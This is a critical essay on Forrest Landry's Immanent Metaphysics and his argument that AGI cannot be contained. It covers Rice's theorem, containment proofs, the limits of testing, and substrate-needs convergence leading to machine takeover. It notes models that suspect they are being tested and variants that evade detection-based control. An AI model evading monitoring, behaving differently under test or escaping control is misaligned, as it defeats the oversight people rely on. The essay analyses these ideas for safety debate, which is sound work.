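# Forrest Landry's Immanent Metaphysics and the argument that AGI cannot be contained

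## Forrest Landry and the system of Immanent Metaphysics

Forrest Landry is an American philosopher, software engineer and woodworker who works outside academia. In AI safety, he is known for arguing that no engineering can keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe and that AGI would eventually make the Earth unlivable. An AGI is an AI system that can act across many domains rather than one or a few. Alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human interests. Landry argues that an AGI cannot stay aligned, and part of his case rests on a distinction between causation and choice from a philosophical system he calls Immanent Metaphysics, or IDM.

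According to *Forrest Landry*, a Mormon transhumanist profile, Landry grew up in rural Maine, the third generation of a family of woodworkers, and went into the forest alone at sixteen. He came away convinced that no spiritual tradition combined depth of feeling with formal precision, and he spent decades trying to build a system that did. During that time he worked on software for the FBI, the military research agency DARPA and the Library of Congress, and founded Magic Flight, a company that makes a portable vaporizer. He set out the system in a book, *An Immanent Metaphysics*. Civilization Emerging's page on the book recommends it only to advanced students, after two easier volumes. The page also traces the motto on the back of the vaporizer, "Love is That Which Enables Choice", to the book's philosophy.

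### What Landry means by metaphysics

Philosophers have mostly used the word "metaphysics" for questions about what exists, which they distinguish from questions about how anyone can know it. Landry uses the word more narrowly. In November 2020 he began a three-part series of interviews with the podcast host Jim Rutt. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 96* starts from Landry's definition of metaphysics as an inquiry into the relation between self and reality or, more briefly, the interaction between the subjective and the objective. Realists begin with a world that exists whether or not anyone looks at it, and idealists begin with mind. Landry begins with the relation between the two, which he treats as a category of its own, separate from both world and mind.

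His argument for starting there borrows from Descartes, who tried to doubt everything and found that he could not doubt his own thinking. Landry adds that whatever is inherent in doubting cannot be doubted either. For example, nobody can doubt the distinction between true and false without using it. Doubting is a process, as are perceiving, comparing and measuring, and Landry concludes that process is more basic than either the knower or the known. His argument from what doubt requires takes an old and respectable form, but his conclusion about process is harder to accept. If people can know the world only by perceiving it, then perceiving comes first in how they learn about the world, but it does not follow that perceiving is more basic than the perceiver or what is perceived. Much of the dispute over the system concerns this inference.

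Landry distinguishes relations, which are timeless like those that mathematicians study, from interactions, which take time and carry information from one side to the other. He defines a self as the product of all the choices a person has made and all the choices that person could still make, or, loosely, memory multiplied by capability. Choice is therefore fundamental to the system, because it is part of the definition of the subject.

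### Three roles and three axioms

In *idm axioms*, a page of passages from the book, Landry claims that the basis of any domain "can be (must be) resolved into exactly three concepts". A domain here is roughly a field of thought with everything that belongs to it, such as language or the physical universe. The three concepts fill three roles, which Landry calls modalities: the immanent, the omniscient and the transcendent. He distinguishes the roles mainly through the axioms, though the names suggest something close at hand, something seen whole from outside and something out of reach.

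Under Axiom I, the immanent is more fundamental than the omniscient and the transcendent, which are conjugate (they form a matched pair).

Axiom II puts the transcendent, the immanent and the omniscient in order, using the terms "class" and "instance". A class is a general whole, or context, and an instance is a specific part, or content. The transcendent as a class precedes the immanent as an instance, the immanent as a class precedes the omniscient as an instance, and the omniscient as a class precedes the transcendent as an instance. The order forms a cycle, but not quite one in which everything precedes itself, because the class always comes first and the instance follows. The wording leaves open whether "precede" refers to time or to logic.

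Under Axiom III, the three are "distinct, inseparable, and non-interchangeable", meaning that no two are the same, none occurs without the others, and none can take another's place.

Three concepts can fill three roles in six ways. Axiom I identifies the immanent concept, which leaves two ways. Swapping the omniscient and the transcendent doesn't affect the truth of Axioms I and III, so only the direction of the cycle in Axiom II can distinguish them. If that direction is unclear in some domain, the assignment of roles is unclear too.

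### Perception, and then choice

Perception is the easiest case. Perceiving is immanent, the perceived is omniscient and the perceiver is transcendent. Axiom III fits well because seeing requires both someone who sees and something seen, and the two cannot exchange roles. Axiom I fits too, at least as a point about meaning, since the words "perceiver" and "perceived" both get their meaning from the verb "perceive".

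Axiom II takes more interpretation. The example of seeing an apple can be read just as naturally in two opposite orders, and nothing in the example itself favors the first over the second. Suppose that a class of perceiver means creatures with eyes in general. In the first order, such creatures must exist before any single glance can happen, sight in general must be possible before this particular apple can count as something seen, and a world of visible things must exist before this particular observer can come into being. In the second, visible things in general come before any single glance, a general practice of perceiving comes before anyone in particular counts as a perceiver, and perceivers in general must exist before this apple can be a thing perceived.

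The triple that matters most for Landry's wider thought is change, causation and choice. On The Jim Rutt Show he matches it to the first triple. Change corresponds to the relation, causation to the objective side and choice to the subjective side. Change is the difference between a before and an after. Causation is regularity in change, so that the same initial conditions lead to the same results. Choice requires that more than one thing could have happened and that someone settled which. Change is thus immanent, causation omniscient and choice transcendent. Axiom I is plausible for this triple, because it is hard to conceive of a cause with no effect or a choice that makes no difference.

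Axiom II can also be made to fit. A range of options comes before a particular change, a series of changes comes before anyone can identify a particular cause, and a world of dependable causes comes before a particular choice. The last holds because nobody can choose sensibly where actions have no predictable results. But a physicist might put the laws of causation before any particular change, which would reverse the cycle.

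A critic would challenge Axiom III. When a stone rolls down a hill on a lifeless planet, there is change and causation but no obvious choice. Landry can answer that the three are inseparable as concepts, not as events, and that to think of a cause is already to think of what might have happened otherwise. A determinist will go further and deny that choice is distinct from causation, because on that view a choice is just another chain of causes, running through a brain. The axioms do not refute this, since they start from the assumption that choice is distinct. In the interview, Landry claims only that the concept of choice is coherent in its own right, as causation is, and deserves the same study.

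Landry's readers have collected many more such triples. deeplizard's *Immanent Metaphysics* arranges them in an interactive table for practice, with a warning that some of the correspondences depend on context and shift with the "mode of consideration". This may be sensible advice for a student, but it also makes the system harder to test, because a triple that seems to break the pattern can always be reordered to fit.

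### What Rutt pressed on, and what holds the axioms up

Landry's main support for the axioms is that the pattern recurs. His favourite example is the universe, which he analyses in terms of creation, existence and interaction. He argues that someone who knew everything about how things came to be, what there is and how things affect one another would know everything about the universe. If he is right, these three concepts are enough, but it doesn't follow that there must be exactly three or that they must be these three. Four concepts, such as space, time, matter and law, would arguably describe the universe just as fully.

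Landry's claims about all domains are also only as definite as the rule for what counts as a domain. In the third interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 128*, Landry says that no domain can sit inside another, and Rutt objects that baseball sits inside team sports. Landry replies that team sports contains only a label that points to baseball, much as a computer program may store the address of a thing and not the thing itself. Rutt accepts this device, but a little later admits that his idea of what makes a domain special is still fuzzy.

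A second kind of support is Landry's claim that the three axioms describe themselves, because each corresponds to one of the three modalities. This property is pleasingly tidy, but it is weak evidence that the axioms are true. The sentence "This sentence has five words" also describes itself correctly, but it gives no information about the rest of the world.

Rutt spent much of the first interview on the question of proof. He called the wish for firm foundations the philosopher's disease, and pointed out that nobody can disprove that the universe sprang into being five seconds ago with everyone's memories in place. He thought it was better to ask what is useful. Landry largely agreed. Landry distinguishes validity, which a mathematician establishes by deriving theorems from axioms, from what he calls soundness, a good match between the structures of two fields. Logicians use "soundness" differently,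 for a valid argument with true premises. Landry said his axioms are a general account of soundness in his sense, so a formal derivation is not the main thing they need.

Landry offers a test instead of a proof. Someone rewrites a body of writing that relies on a vague concept, using the clarified concept instead, and asks the original writers and their readers whether they now understand it better. If they do, the concept has what Landry calls reifying power, the power to turn something vague into something definite. He told Rutt that he had run private experiments of this kind for nearly thirty years, with very good results. These results are hard to assess because the experiments were private. The test also measures clarity, which false theories can provide too. The doctrine of the four humours, for example, made medicine seem well organised for centuries.

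Rutt's other main objection was that the moon existed before anybody perceived it, which seemed to him to make the moon prior to the perception. Landry agreed that the moon does not depend on perception if perceiving means anything like human consciousness, and that it is a good working rule that large objects stay put when nobody looks. The rule fails for single particles, whose existence may be ambiguous until something interacts with them. But he held firmly that people can establish that a thing exists only by interacting with it, and that interaction is therefore the more basic notion. This again raises the gap between knowing and being. Landry answers that people can work only at the conceptual level, which a realist like Rutt has no reason to accept.

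*EP109 Forrest Landry on Immanent Metaphysics* (2021), the second part of the series on The Jim Rutt Show, covered the modalities, the axioms, and causality and determinism. In the first part, Rutt asked for a concrete case of reifying power, and Landry pointed to a result that they did not reach until the third part.

### The incommensuration theorem

According to Landry's incommensuration theorem, no act or body of knowledge can have both perfect symmetry and perfect continuity. As he explained it to Rutt, the argument starts from the idea that all knowing is comparison. Measuring, perceiving and receiving a message are all ways of passing from not knowing to knowing, and each involves three pairs of ingredients: sameness and difference, content and context, and subjective and objective. For instance, a painting is content, and the wall, the museum and even the visitor's mood are its context.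 Landry builds four definitions from the first two pairs.

| Concept | Content | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | same | different |
| Continuity | same | same |
| Asymmetry | different | different |
| Discontinuity | different | same |

A law of nature is symmetric in this sense because the same law holds in different places. A smooth curve is continuous because a tiny step along it never produces a jump.

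Next Landry combines the concepts two at a time and counts the samenesses and differences in each pair. He reasons that sameness never occurs without difference, so a legitimate pair must have equal numbers of each. Symmetry with continuity fails because it has three samenesses and one difference. Of the six possible pairs of different concepts, only two balance: symmetry with discontinuity, and continuity with asymmetry. Symmetry paired with itself would also balance, but Landry sets such cases aside because they add nothing new. He takes the first pair to describe finished, third-person knowledge, with its general laws and separate symbols, and the second to describe first-person experience, which flows without breaks and runs only from past to future. The name refers to the fact that neither can absorb the other.

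The counting is correct, but the premise doesn't support the rule that samenesses and differences must be equal in number. If sameness and difference are inseparable, every combination must contain at least one of each, and symmetry with continuity does, with three samenesses and one difference. Continuity on its own has two samenesses and no difference, so it would break even this weaker rule, yet Landry treats it as a valid concept.

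Mathematicians and physicists also speak of continuous symmetries, which is a difficulty for Landry because he says that his definitions match their use of these terms. A circle, for example, has a continuous symmetry because it looks the same when turned through any angle, however small. Physicists derive the conservation of energy and momentum from continuous symmetries. Landry could reply that his theorem concerns perfect knowledge and not circles, but he would then have to give up some of the support he draws from ordinary usage.

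Landry still draws large conclusions from his theorem, including one about Kurt Gödel's work. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system of a standard kind that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor refute. Landry identifies consistency with symmetry and completeness with continuity, and presents Gödel's result as a special case of his own with a much simpler proof. That cannot be right as it stands. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is both consistent and complete. If the two identifications were exact, Landry's theorem would rule that system out. Gödel's theorem depends on how much a system can express, which a count of samenesses and differences does not measure.

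Landry also draws a conclusion about the work of John Bell, who showed that no theory with local hidden variables, in which particles carry definite properties and influences travel no faster than light, can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Landry reads this as a clash between lawfulness, which he equates with symmetry, and locality, which he equates with continuity. Rutt, who follows the interpretation of quantum mechanics as a hobby, objected that this overstates Bell's result. Two interpretations that are still viable avoid Bell's theorem while keeping both causality and locality: many-worlds, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, and superdeterminism, in which everything, including the experimenter's decisions, is predetermined. If the incommensuration theorem ruled out combining causality and locality, it would eliminate both interpretations,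 which no physicist has managed to do.

Landry took up the challenge for many-worlds, arguing that it has no subject, no true randomness and no arrow of time, so it leaves out the first-person measurement on which science depends. He also used Gödel to argue that it must leave some universes undescribed. But unprovable statements in arithmetic do not imply unreachable universes, and Landry gave no step from one to the other. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the first interview, where he agreed that his system does not depend on any verdict on locality. Rutt liked the argument and said he wished he knew the right physicist to take it to.

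A physicist or a logician would be a good reader for the theorem. Ronin Institute's *Updates to Landry’s Work on Metaphysics* lists Landry as a research scholar of the institute, which supports scholars who work independently of universities. The post relays his invitation to comment on the theorem and notes that it does not necessarily reflect the institute's views. The invitation, a study tool and a series of friendly if sceptical interviews do not amount to an assessment by academic philosophers.

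## Why Landry says engineering cannot control AGI

In March 2023 Landry returned to Rutt's podcast for two interviews about AI, the first on the day OpenAI released GPT-4. He applied his distinction between causation and choice to algorithms. An algorithm turns inputs into outputs by fixed rules, so Landry counts it as causation, along with any machine that runs it. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, he argues that machinery can never replace choice and that no algorithm can replace human values.

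The point came up when Rutt suggested that socialist planning had failed because nobody could do the calculations, and that AI might soon be able to. Landry thought the calculations were never the main problem. He said that people have become very skilled with causation but not with choosing together, and that under any fixed system of rules somebody will find a way to arrange the inputs for private benefit. Rutt called this a bit of a straw man, since he imagined people deciding roughly what to produce and machines only coordinating the work. Landry asked how people would know that a machine in charge of production was still working for them. Rutt proposed watching it closely, and Landry replied that whoever does the watching gains power over everyone else.

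Most of this argument does not depend on metaphysics. It describes what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another who cannot fully check what the first does. A determinist can worry about this problem as much as Landry does.

The metaphysics matters more when Landry argues about all possible tools rather than particular failures. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, he argues that engineering and mathematics are too narrow to hold back the pressures that an AGI would create. He concludes that any remedy must come from outside those fields, and the only one he sees is for people to choose together not to start building AGI.

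A determinist could support that remedy too, by arguing that people should not build what they cannot control. Landry's distinction does not support the stronger claim he needs, that no future technique could ever help because every technique is causal. A car's brakes are purely causal, and they serve the driver's choices. Even if machinery cannot decide what people should want, it may still keep a system within limits that people have chosen. A ban on AGI would itself depend on causal means such as inspections and penalties. Landry distrusts institutions that run on rules, so he puts his hope in communities based on care and in wiser individual choices. Rutt liked the idea but doubted that it could mature as fast as AI was improving.

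### Symmetry and certainty

Landry also told Rutt that symmetry, causation and quantum uncertainty set hard limits on control, but he did not derive these limits in the interview. The symmetry limit would most naturally come from his incommensuration theorem, which has serious gaps. Quantum uncertainty does prevent anyone from measuring a particle's exact position and exact momentum at once, but that does not by itself limit how well people can predict programs. Chip designers work around it every day, and a processor gives the same answer to the same sum millions of times over.

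Landry also appeals to symmetry in "Challenge to the notion that anything is (maybe) possible with AGI", an essay on the forum LessWrong. Many of the forum's members think nobody should assign any claim a probability of exactly 100%. According to one commenter's summary, Landry argues that all logical reasoning rests on axioms about symmetry, that people must accept these with complete certainty, and that there is little point in presenting a proof about AGI to anyone who refuses to. The commenter complained that the essay never specifies the axioms. He also pointed to research on logical induction, a method for assigning coherent probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, which lets someone reason well about mathematics while remaining slightly unsure of it.

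Landry is right that some results deserve enormous confidence, as another commenter granted. But the dispute over 100% certainty makes little difference to AGI. We can only be as confident in a conclusion as its proof's premises allow, and a sceptic who is 99.9999% sure of a theorem can still doubt that it applies to a particular machine. Landry needs to defend the premises that connect the mathematics to real AI systems, and the essay postpones that defence until readers have accepted his view of certainty.

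### The five requirements

Both interviews contain a more concrete argument, which does not depend on the metaphysics. Landry lists five things that people would need to do to keep an AGI safe. For an AGI that ran a city's water supply, they would be roughly these:

1. Know the inputs, such as the sensor readings and requests that will reach the system.
2. Model the system, so as to understand how it turns those inputs into actions.
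3. Predict the outputs, for instance which valves it will open and when.
4. Judge the predicted outputs against a standard of safety, such as clean water at every tap.
5. Constrain the system, by blocking a dangerous input or stopping a dangerous action in time.

Landry holds that safety requires all five, so the failure of any one would make it impossible. He then argues that all five fail, some for mathematical reasons and some for physical ones.

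The list sensibly describes one way to control something, but there are others. A fuse cuts off a dangerous current without any model of the appliance that caused it. Engineers can often constrain something they can't predict if a simple device can detect a sign of danger. Landry could reply that an AGI's most harmful actions might have no such sign. That may be true, but this claim about AGI needs its own evidence, which the list doesn't provide.

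His standard also shifts between the interviews. In the first, he says that people cannot always know the inputs completely and accurately, and he describes the other four failures in similarly absolute terms. In the second, he grants that people can know the inputs and the likely behaviour approximately. He asks for enough assurance to pass a threshold, like the one the US Federal Aviation Administration sets for aircraft. This standard is much fairer, but it changes what he has to prove. Aircraft designers don't know every gust that a plane will meet, and planes are still safe enough to fly. To show that AGI must fall below the threshold, he needs a reason why even approximate knowledge is impossible. He looks for it in Rice's theorem, which Rutt picked out as the central theme of Landry's writing on AI.

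### Rice's theorem

Landry introduces the theorem with a story in which a radio telescope picks up a message from an alien civilisation and somebody has to decide whether it is safe to read. The message might work like a computer virus, so the question becomes whether one program can examine another and establish that it is harmless.

The underlying result is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could use it to write a program D that reads the text of any program and determines whether that program would halt when given its own text. D then runs forever if the program would halt, and halts if it wouldn't. When given its own text, D would therefore halt if and only if it ran forever, which is impossible, so the algorithm cannot exist.

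Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. His theorem concerns properties of what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single algorithm can determine correctly, in finite time, whether any given program has it. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is under a thousand lines long, which an algorithm can easily check.

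Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, worked through the case of harm. Suppose that a perfect safety checker existed. Choose any machine M and any input x, and write a new program Q with two steps:

1. Run M on x, cut off from the outside world.
2. Do something forbidden.

Q does the forbidden thing only after its first step ends, so Q is unsafe if M halts on x and safe if M never halts. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether M halts on x. Since M can be any program and x any input, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so no perfect safety checker for all programs can exist.

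To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any other program and would take the state of the world as input. They conclude that no algorithm can block every harmful action by such a machine while allowing every harmless one.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof concerns a checker that must handle every program, including ones built to defeat it, like Q. Engineers need to check only the program they intend to run. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) by comparing the problem to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

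Rice's theorem also allows a checker to avoid mistakes by answering "safe" when it finds a proof of safety and "don't know" otherwise. An engineer who runs only the programs marked "safe" will reject some harmless ones, but will never run a harmful one as long as the proofs are correct and cover the relevant harms. Designers can make approval more likely by building systems from parts that are easy to check. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but add that infinitely many provably aligned models can be built from a finite set of provably aligned operations.

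AI has recently made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees cover only particular entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a modelled processor and operating system. They also concern crashes, which are far easier to define than harm to people. The results show that Rice's theorem does not prevent the verification of large numbers of useful programs, but nobody has yet done anything similar for the alignment of a large neural network.

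Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argued that restricted programs may be enough to schedule trains, but that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work under such restrictions. CSER answered that even a very capable AI does not need to run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. Restricting an AI's programs is harder now that AI agents routinely write and run their own code, but an engineer can still give each program a time limit and a short list of permitted actions.

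Engineers can even prove some things about a system without understanding what is inside it. For example, a program could run any machine M for up to an hour and then print either "yes" or "no", whatever M has computed. Anyone can prove that the program will never print anything else, however clever M is. But an AI that can say only "yes" or "no" can't help much, and even one word can mislead the person who reads it. Engineers need to give an AI enough freedom to be useful without giving it enough to be dangerous, and Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether they can.

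Other writers who think perfect containment is impossible draw milder conclusions than Landry. Alfonseca and colleagues expect that, at best, engineers will be able to make the error rate as small as they like but never zero. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, cites their proof along with four other kinds of limit, and recommends managing risk instead of seeking complete control, including by monitoring systems as they run and keeping people involved in decisions. Neither work shows that such measures would be enough for an AGI, but both treat partial assurance as possible, which Landry denies.

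### Ten percent over ten minutes

Landry told Rutt that, in the general case, Rice's theorem prevents anyone from asserting that an AI will be even 10% aligned for ten minutes. In his view, the theorem rules out approximations as well as certainty, leaving people with no information at all about what the system will do.

The time limit undermines this claim. Undecidability arises because a program might run forever, and nobody watching it can be sure that it won't halt a moment later. A computer can carry out only a finite number of steps in ten minutes, so anyone can find out what a program does in that time on a given input by running it in isolation and waiting.

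The same holds for all possible inputs together. Suppose the system can read at most 1,000 bits in ten minutes. There are then 2<sup>1000</sup> possible input streams, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. A checker could in principle run the system on every one and, given a definite test of what counts as aligned, calculate exactly how often it passed. If the system uses random numbers, the checker can treat them as extra input. Nobody could carry out that many runs in practice, but the obstacle is now the amount of computation, which engineers can reduce. A proof may cover a huge number of inputs at once, and a good sample can support an estimate.

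Landry objects that running the program already means taking the risk, just as reading the alien message does. This is a fair warning about careless tests, but it has less force against a test on a sealed computer that reports only "pass" or "fail". A harder problem is that the sealed computer must simulate a world, and the simulation may leave out whatever would go wrong in the real one. Engineers may also disagree about what "10% aligned" means. These practical difficulties are serious but do not come from Rice's theorem. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, its author wrote that Rutt's questions jump around, which makes the discussion harder to follow, and that Landry's answers on the theorem need more explanation.

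Landry also uses Rice's theorem to argue that machines cannot take over the oversight of AI from people. This argument may tacitly depend on his metaphysics. The theorem applies to every algorithm, so if a computer could in principle simulate human judgement, human overseers would face the same limit. Landry could exempt them by insisting that choice is not a causal process. But he would have to explain how a power to choose helps anyone foresee what a program will do, since a person who reads the program Q has no special way of knowing whether M will halt.

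### Bridges and test probes

Rutt doubted that the theorem was relevant. He pointed out that nobody can guarantee that a bridge will never fail either. An engineer will not design one to survive a 500-mile-an-hour wind, and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted apart. Engineers reduce the risk until the bridge is safe enough to use, and Rutt thought AI safety should be treated the same way.

Landry replied that engineers can calculate how a bridge will respond to a load, and that the real bridge will behave much like their model. More work brings their estimate closer to the truth. Landry believes that an AI is fundamentally chaotic, so more work brings no improvement. He compared the difference to that between two infinite sums. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on gets closer to 1, whereas 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually grows past any number.

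Landry is right that engineers understand bridges far better than they understand large neural networks. But chaos and undecidability are different, and neither implies a complete lack of information. The weather is chaotic, yet forecasters can predict tomorrow's temperature fairly well. Landry's example of unpredictability is a random number generator, where a computer can find the next number only by running the algorithm. A programmer can still prove that every number will fall between 0 and 1. Safety usually depends on staying within bounds like these, and people can sometimes establish them without predicting each step.

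Rutt also suggested sending a language model a million probes and studying the statistics of its answers. If none produced a failure, a statistician could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about three in a million. That bound is useful, but a model that answered a billion requests a day could still fail up to about 3,000 times daily. The estimate also holds only if the probes resemble the requests the model will later receive.

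Landry agreed with the basic idea but disputed this last condition. People publish what a chatbot writes, and developers then train the next version on it, so the system's outputs gradually change its inputs. When a program trains by playing against itself, this loop can take only days. Landry argued that the old statistics then stop applying and that the system may settle into a stable pattern that nobody foresaw and that could be catastrophic. Testers might not know which features of its behaviour to measure.

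This is his best reply in either interview, and it doesn't depend on Rice's theorem or the metaphysics. It shows that test results go out of date, but not that they were worthless at the time. Developers can test each new version, and Landry himself described the loop through published text as very slow. His objection would be decisive only if the system changed faster than anyone could test it, or if the damage came from something no test measured.

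Since then, a different problem with testing has emerged. Advanced models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. This suspicion may not change how a model behaves, but if it does, a million probes will measure its behavior under test, and running more won't correct the error.

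## Substrate-needs convergence: why Landry expects machines to displace life

Landry's point about chatbots training on their predecessors' answers also applies to machines' effects on the physical world. Those effects influence which machines people build next, and perhaps one day which machines other machines build. Landry thinks this feedback loop would make the Earth unlivable even if nobody ever built an AI that wanted to harm anyone. He calls the process substrate-needs convergence, where "substrate" means the physical material of a system.

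Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from Landry and rewrote it for AI safety researchers, explains it in *The Control Problem* (2023). Will Petillo divides it into nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), the first of five posts in the series *Substrate Needs Convergence*. Petillo argues only that the conclusion is plausible, while Landry and Ellen consider it certain. The reasoning comes down to six claims:

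1. The parts of a large machine system vary. Hardware wears out, its replacements differ slightly, and a system that learns keeps changing its own code.
2. Some variants affect their surroundings in ways that help them last or multiply.
3. These variants become more common over time, without any plan or motive.
4. Machines need conditions that kill living things, so the variants that spread push the environment toward those conditions.
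5. People gradually drop out of production and stop acting as a constraint.
6. No control system, including the AI's own, can correct enough of these effects to reverse the drift.

Suppose thousands of automated factories each run a maintenance program that learns from experience. One copy happens to order spare parts earlier than the rest. Its factory breaks down less often, so the owners install that copy in other factories. Before long most factories stockpile parts, and the mines that supply them have grown, although nobody planned either change.

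The first three claims are ordinary evolutionary reasoning. When Rutt objected on The Jim Rutt Show that a neural network has no desire to preserve itself, Landry agreed. He said the first cells had no such desire either, but the ones that couldn't reproduce are no longer here. Rutt recognised this as survivorship bias.

The argument applies only to machinery that can sustain itself. Ellen defines general AI as machinery that learns and can maintain and replace its own parts without people. By that definition, nobody has built general AI yet, because people still run the mines, power stations and chip factories that today's models depend on.

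### Selection without a motive

AI safety researchers more often discuss instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek similar means, such as resources and survival. An AI built to cure a disease, for example, might plan to acquire more computers to help it do so. Ellen attributes instrumental convergence to optimisation inside the system for explicit goals, and substrate-needs convergence to selection outside the system for needs it may not represent at all. He compares the second process to the evolution of feathers. Small dinosaurs did not plan to fly, but some of the projections on their front legs turned out to be useful for gliding.

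The argument also doesn't require a fast takeoff, in which an AI slightly smarter than people redesigns itself and becomes vastly more intelligent within hours or days. Landry told Rutt that the machines could be a tenth as smart as people and still evolve in the direction he fears. He doesn't dismiss a fast takeoff, though, and thinks self-sustaining machines would keep the conditions for one in place indefinitely, so a disaster could still happen after years without one.

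The difference matters for alignment because giving an AI good goals should remove a danger that comes from its goals, but if the danger comes from selection, a well-meaning AI could still lose control of its own parts. Petillo therefore adds to the usual requirements that systems that start out safe must stay safe at scale and over the long term.

### A worked example

Rutt tested his understanding by imagining 10,000 early AGIs in 2050, of which only a few tend to expand. He suggested that those few would dominate by 2100. Landry agreed that this was the argument.

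Suppose, for illustration, that 9,999 systems replace themselves exactly once per generation, while a variant starting from one system grows in number by an average of 1%. The variant would equal the rest after about 926 generations (1.01<sup>n</sup> = 9,999). That is 77 years if each generation lasts a month, and more than nine centuries if each lasts a year. To catch up within Rutt's fifty years, with one generation a year, the variant would need to grow by about 20% per generation.

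Now suppose that controllers find and remove a fraction r of the variants each generation. The number of variants then changes by a factor of 1.01 × (1 − r), which is below 1 whenever r is just over 0.99%. Removing one variant in a hundred each generation would be enough to stop them from spreading. The controllers also don't have to prevent new variants from appearing. If one appears every generation and the controllers remove 5% of variants each time, the number settles at around 25.

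Ellen would reply that the controllers remove the variants they can detect, rather than a random selection, which leaves the others to multiply, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. If a variant escapes detection completely, r is zero and it spreads as it would if nothing were being removed. This is a serious problem for any control system that relies on recognising bad behaviour. But controllers can also ration something that every variant needs, such as chips or electricity, without recognising any of them. The mathematics of selection doesn't determine whether control succeeds, so the conclusion depends on the sixth claim, that control must fail.

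In *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*, Petillo expresses the same dependence as y = x<sup>a</sup> − x<sup>b</sup>, where x is the AI's capability and y is its effect on the world, with positive values good. The exponent a describes how fast the power of control grows with capability, and b describes how fast the amount that needs controlling grows. Once x is above 1, the result is bad if b is larger than a, and greater capability makes it worse. If a is larger, greater capability helps. The disagreement is therefore over which exponent is larger, and nobody has measured either.

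### Furnaces, land and energy

To support the fourth claim, Landry compares the chemistry of life with that of machines. On The Jim Rutt Show, he says that living things use a small set of elements at around room temperature, whereas making machines takes temperatures well above 500 °C and often around 1,500 °C. Once built, computers run best in cold, dry and sterile surroundings. Anything machines did to favour themselves would therefore be hostile to life.

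But a furnace only has to be hot on the inside. Steelworks have operated at around 1,500 °C for more than a century with towns beside them, and technicians can walk around a data centre in ordinary clothes. Ellen warns that temperature and pressure are misleading examples because operators can control them locally. He worries more about innumerable other conditions that machines would need and no control system would track. Pollution does sometimes spread for decades before anyone acts, as lead from petrol did. Still, Ellen doesn't identify any conditions that machines need and can't confine to their factories, which his argument requires.

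Rutt doubted that machines would take up enough land to matter. He guessed that all the world's chip factories would fit into a hundred square miles and its data centres into a thousand, and said that farming had done far more damage to other species. Landry answered that he didn't expect foundries to cover the planet, but that their mines and waste affect a much larger area than the buildings do, and that demand for technology keeps growing. Growth does matter more than the present area. On Rutt's figures, the buildings occupy about 0.002% of the Earth's land, but if that area doubled every ten years, they would cover all of it in under 160 years.

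Rutt expected such growth to stop because it can't continue forever. Landry made a similar point about energy, but got a number wrong. He said that if energy use kept growing at its historical rate, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hotter than the Sun's well before 400 years had passed. People now use about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth would have to give off about 1.6 billion times as much to be as hot as the Sun's surface. At 2.3% growth a year, that would take a little over 900 years. Rutt's rough estimate that humanity's burden on the environment has grown 130-fold since 1700 implies only about 1.5% a year, which would take some 1,400 years. Landry may have been thinking of the boiling point of water, which the surface would reach in a little over 400 years at 2.3%. The error doesn't affect his broader point, since life would end long before the Earth became as hot as the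 Sun.

Rutt proposed limiting each person's energy use to 4,000 watts, roughly the level in Portugal. For eight billion people that is 32 trillion watts, less than 0.03% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, so waste heat would not be a problem. Landry liked the idea of people making such choices together. Such a limit could also restrain machines if it covered their energy use, but only while people could still enforce it.

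### How people leave the loop

Landry expects people to lose that power gradually, and often willingly. Chip factories already keep workers away from the most delicate steps because dust and moisture ruin the product. Students won't spend years learning a skill that nobody will pay for. Rutt added that he would rather sit on a beach than shovel manure.

Landry divides the economy into markets for physical labour, intelligence and reproduction. Machines already outdo people at much physical work and are catching up in intelligence, and they would never need people for reproduction. As people become less useful, he argues, machines will increasingly produce for other machines, which he calls economic decoupling. Ellen adds that the machines would eventually stop exchanging resources with people at all.

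Landry's forecast about labour is plausible, though an economist might object that people can still gain by trading with someone who is better at everything, because the better producer's time is limited. Those gains are real but may be too small to live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but most lost their jobs because their work no longer paid for their feed.

Someone who owns shares in a factory can live well without working there. Rutt imagined society owning the machines and everyone enjoying the results. Landry recalled the Luddites, the textile workers whose employers kept the profits from automated looms. Their experience is a good reason to fear inequality, but the loom owners were people, and Landry has to explain how even the owners lose control. He suggests that rulers will avoid teaching their heirs to run the machinery, for fear that the heirs will overthrow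 them, until nobody knows how to run it. Some rulers might do that, but others would train a successor or hire engineers.

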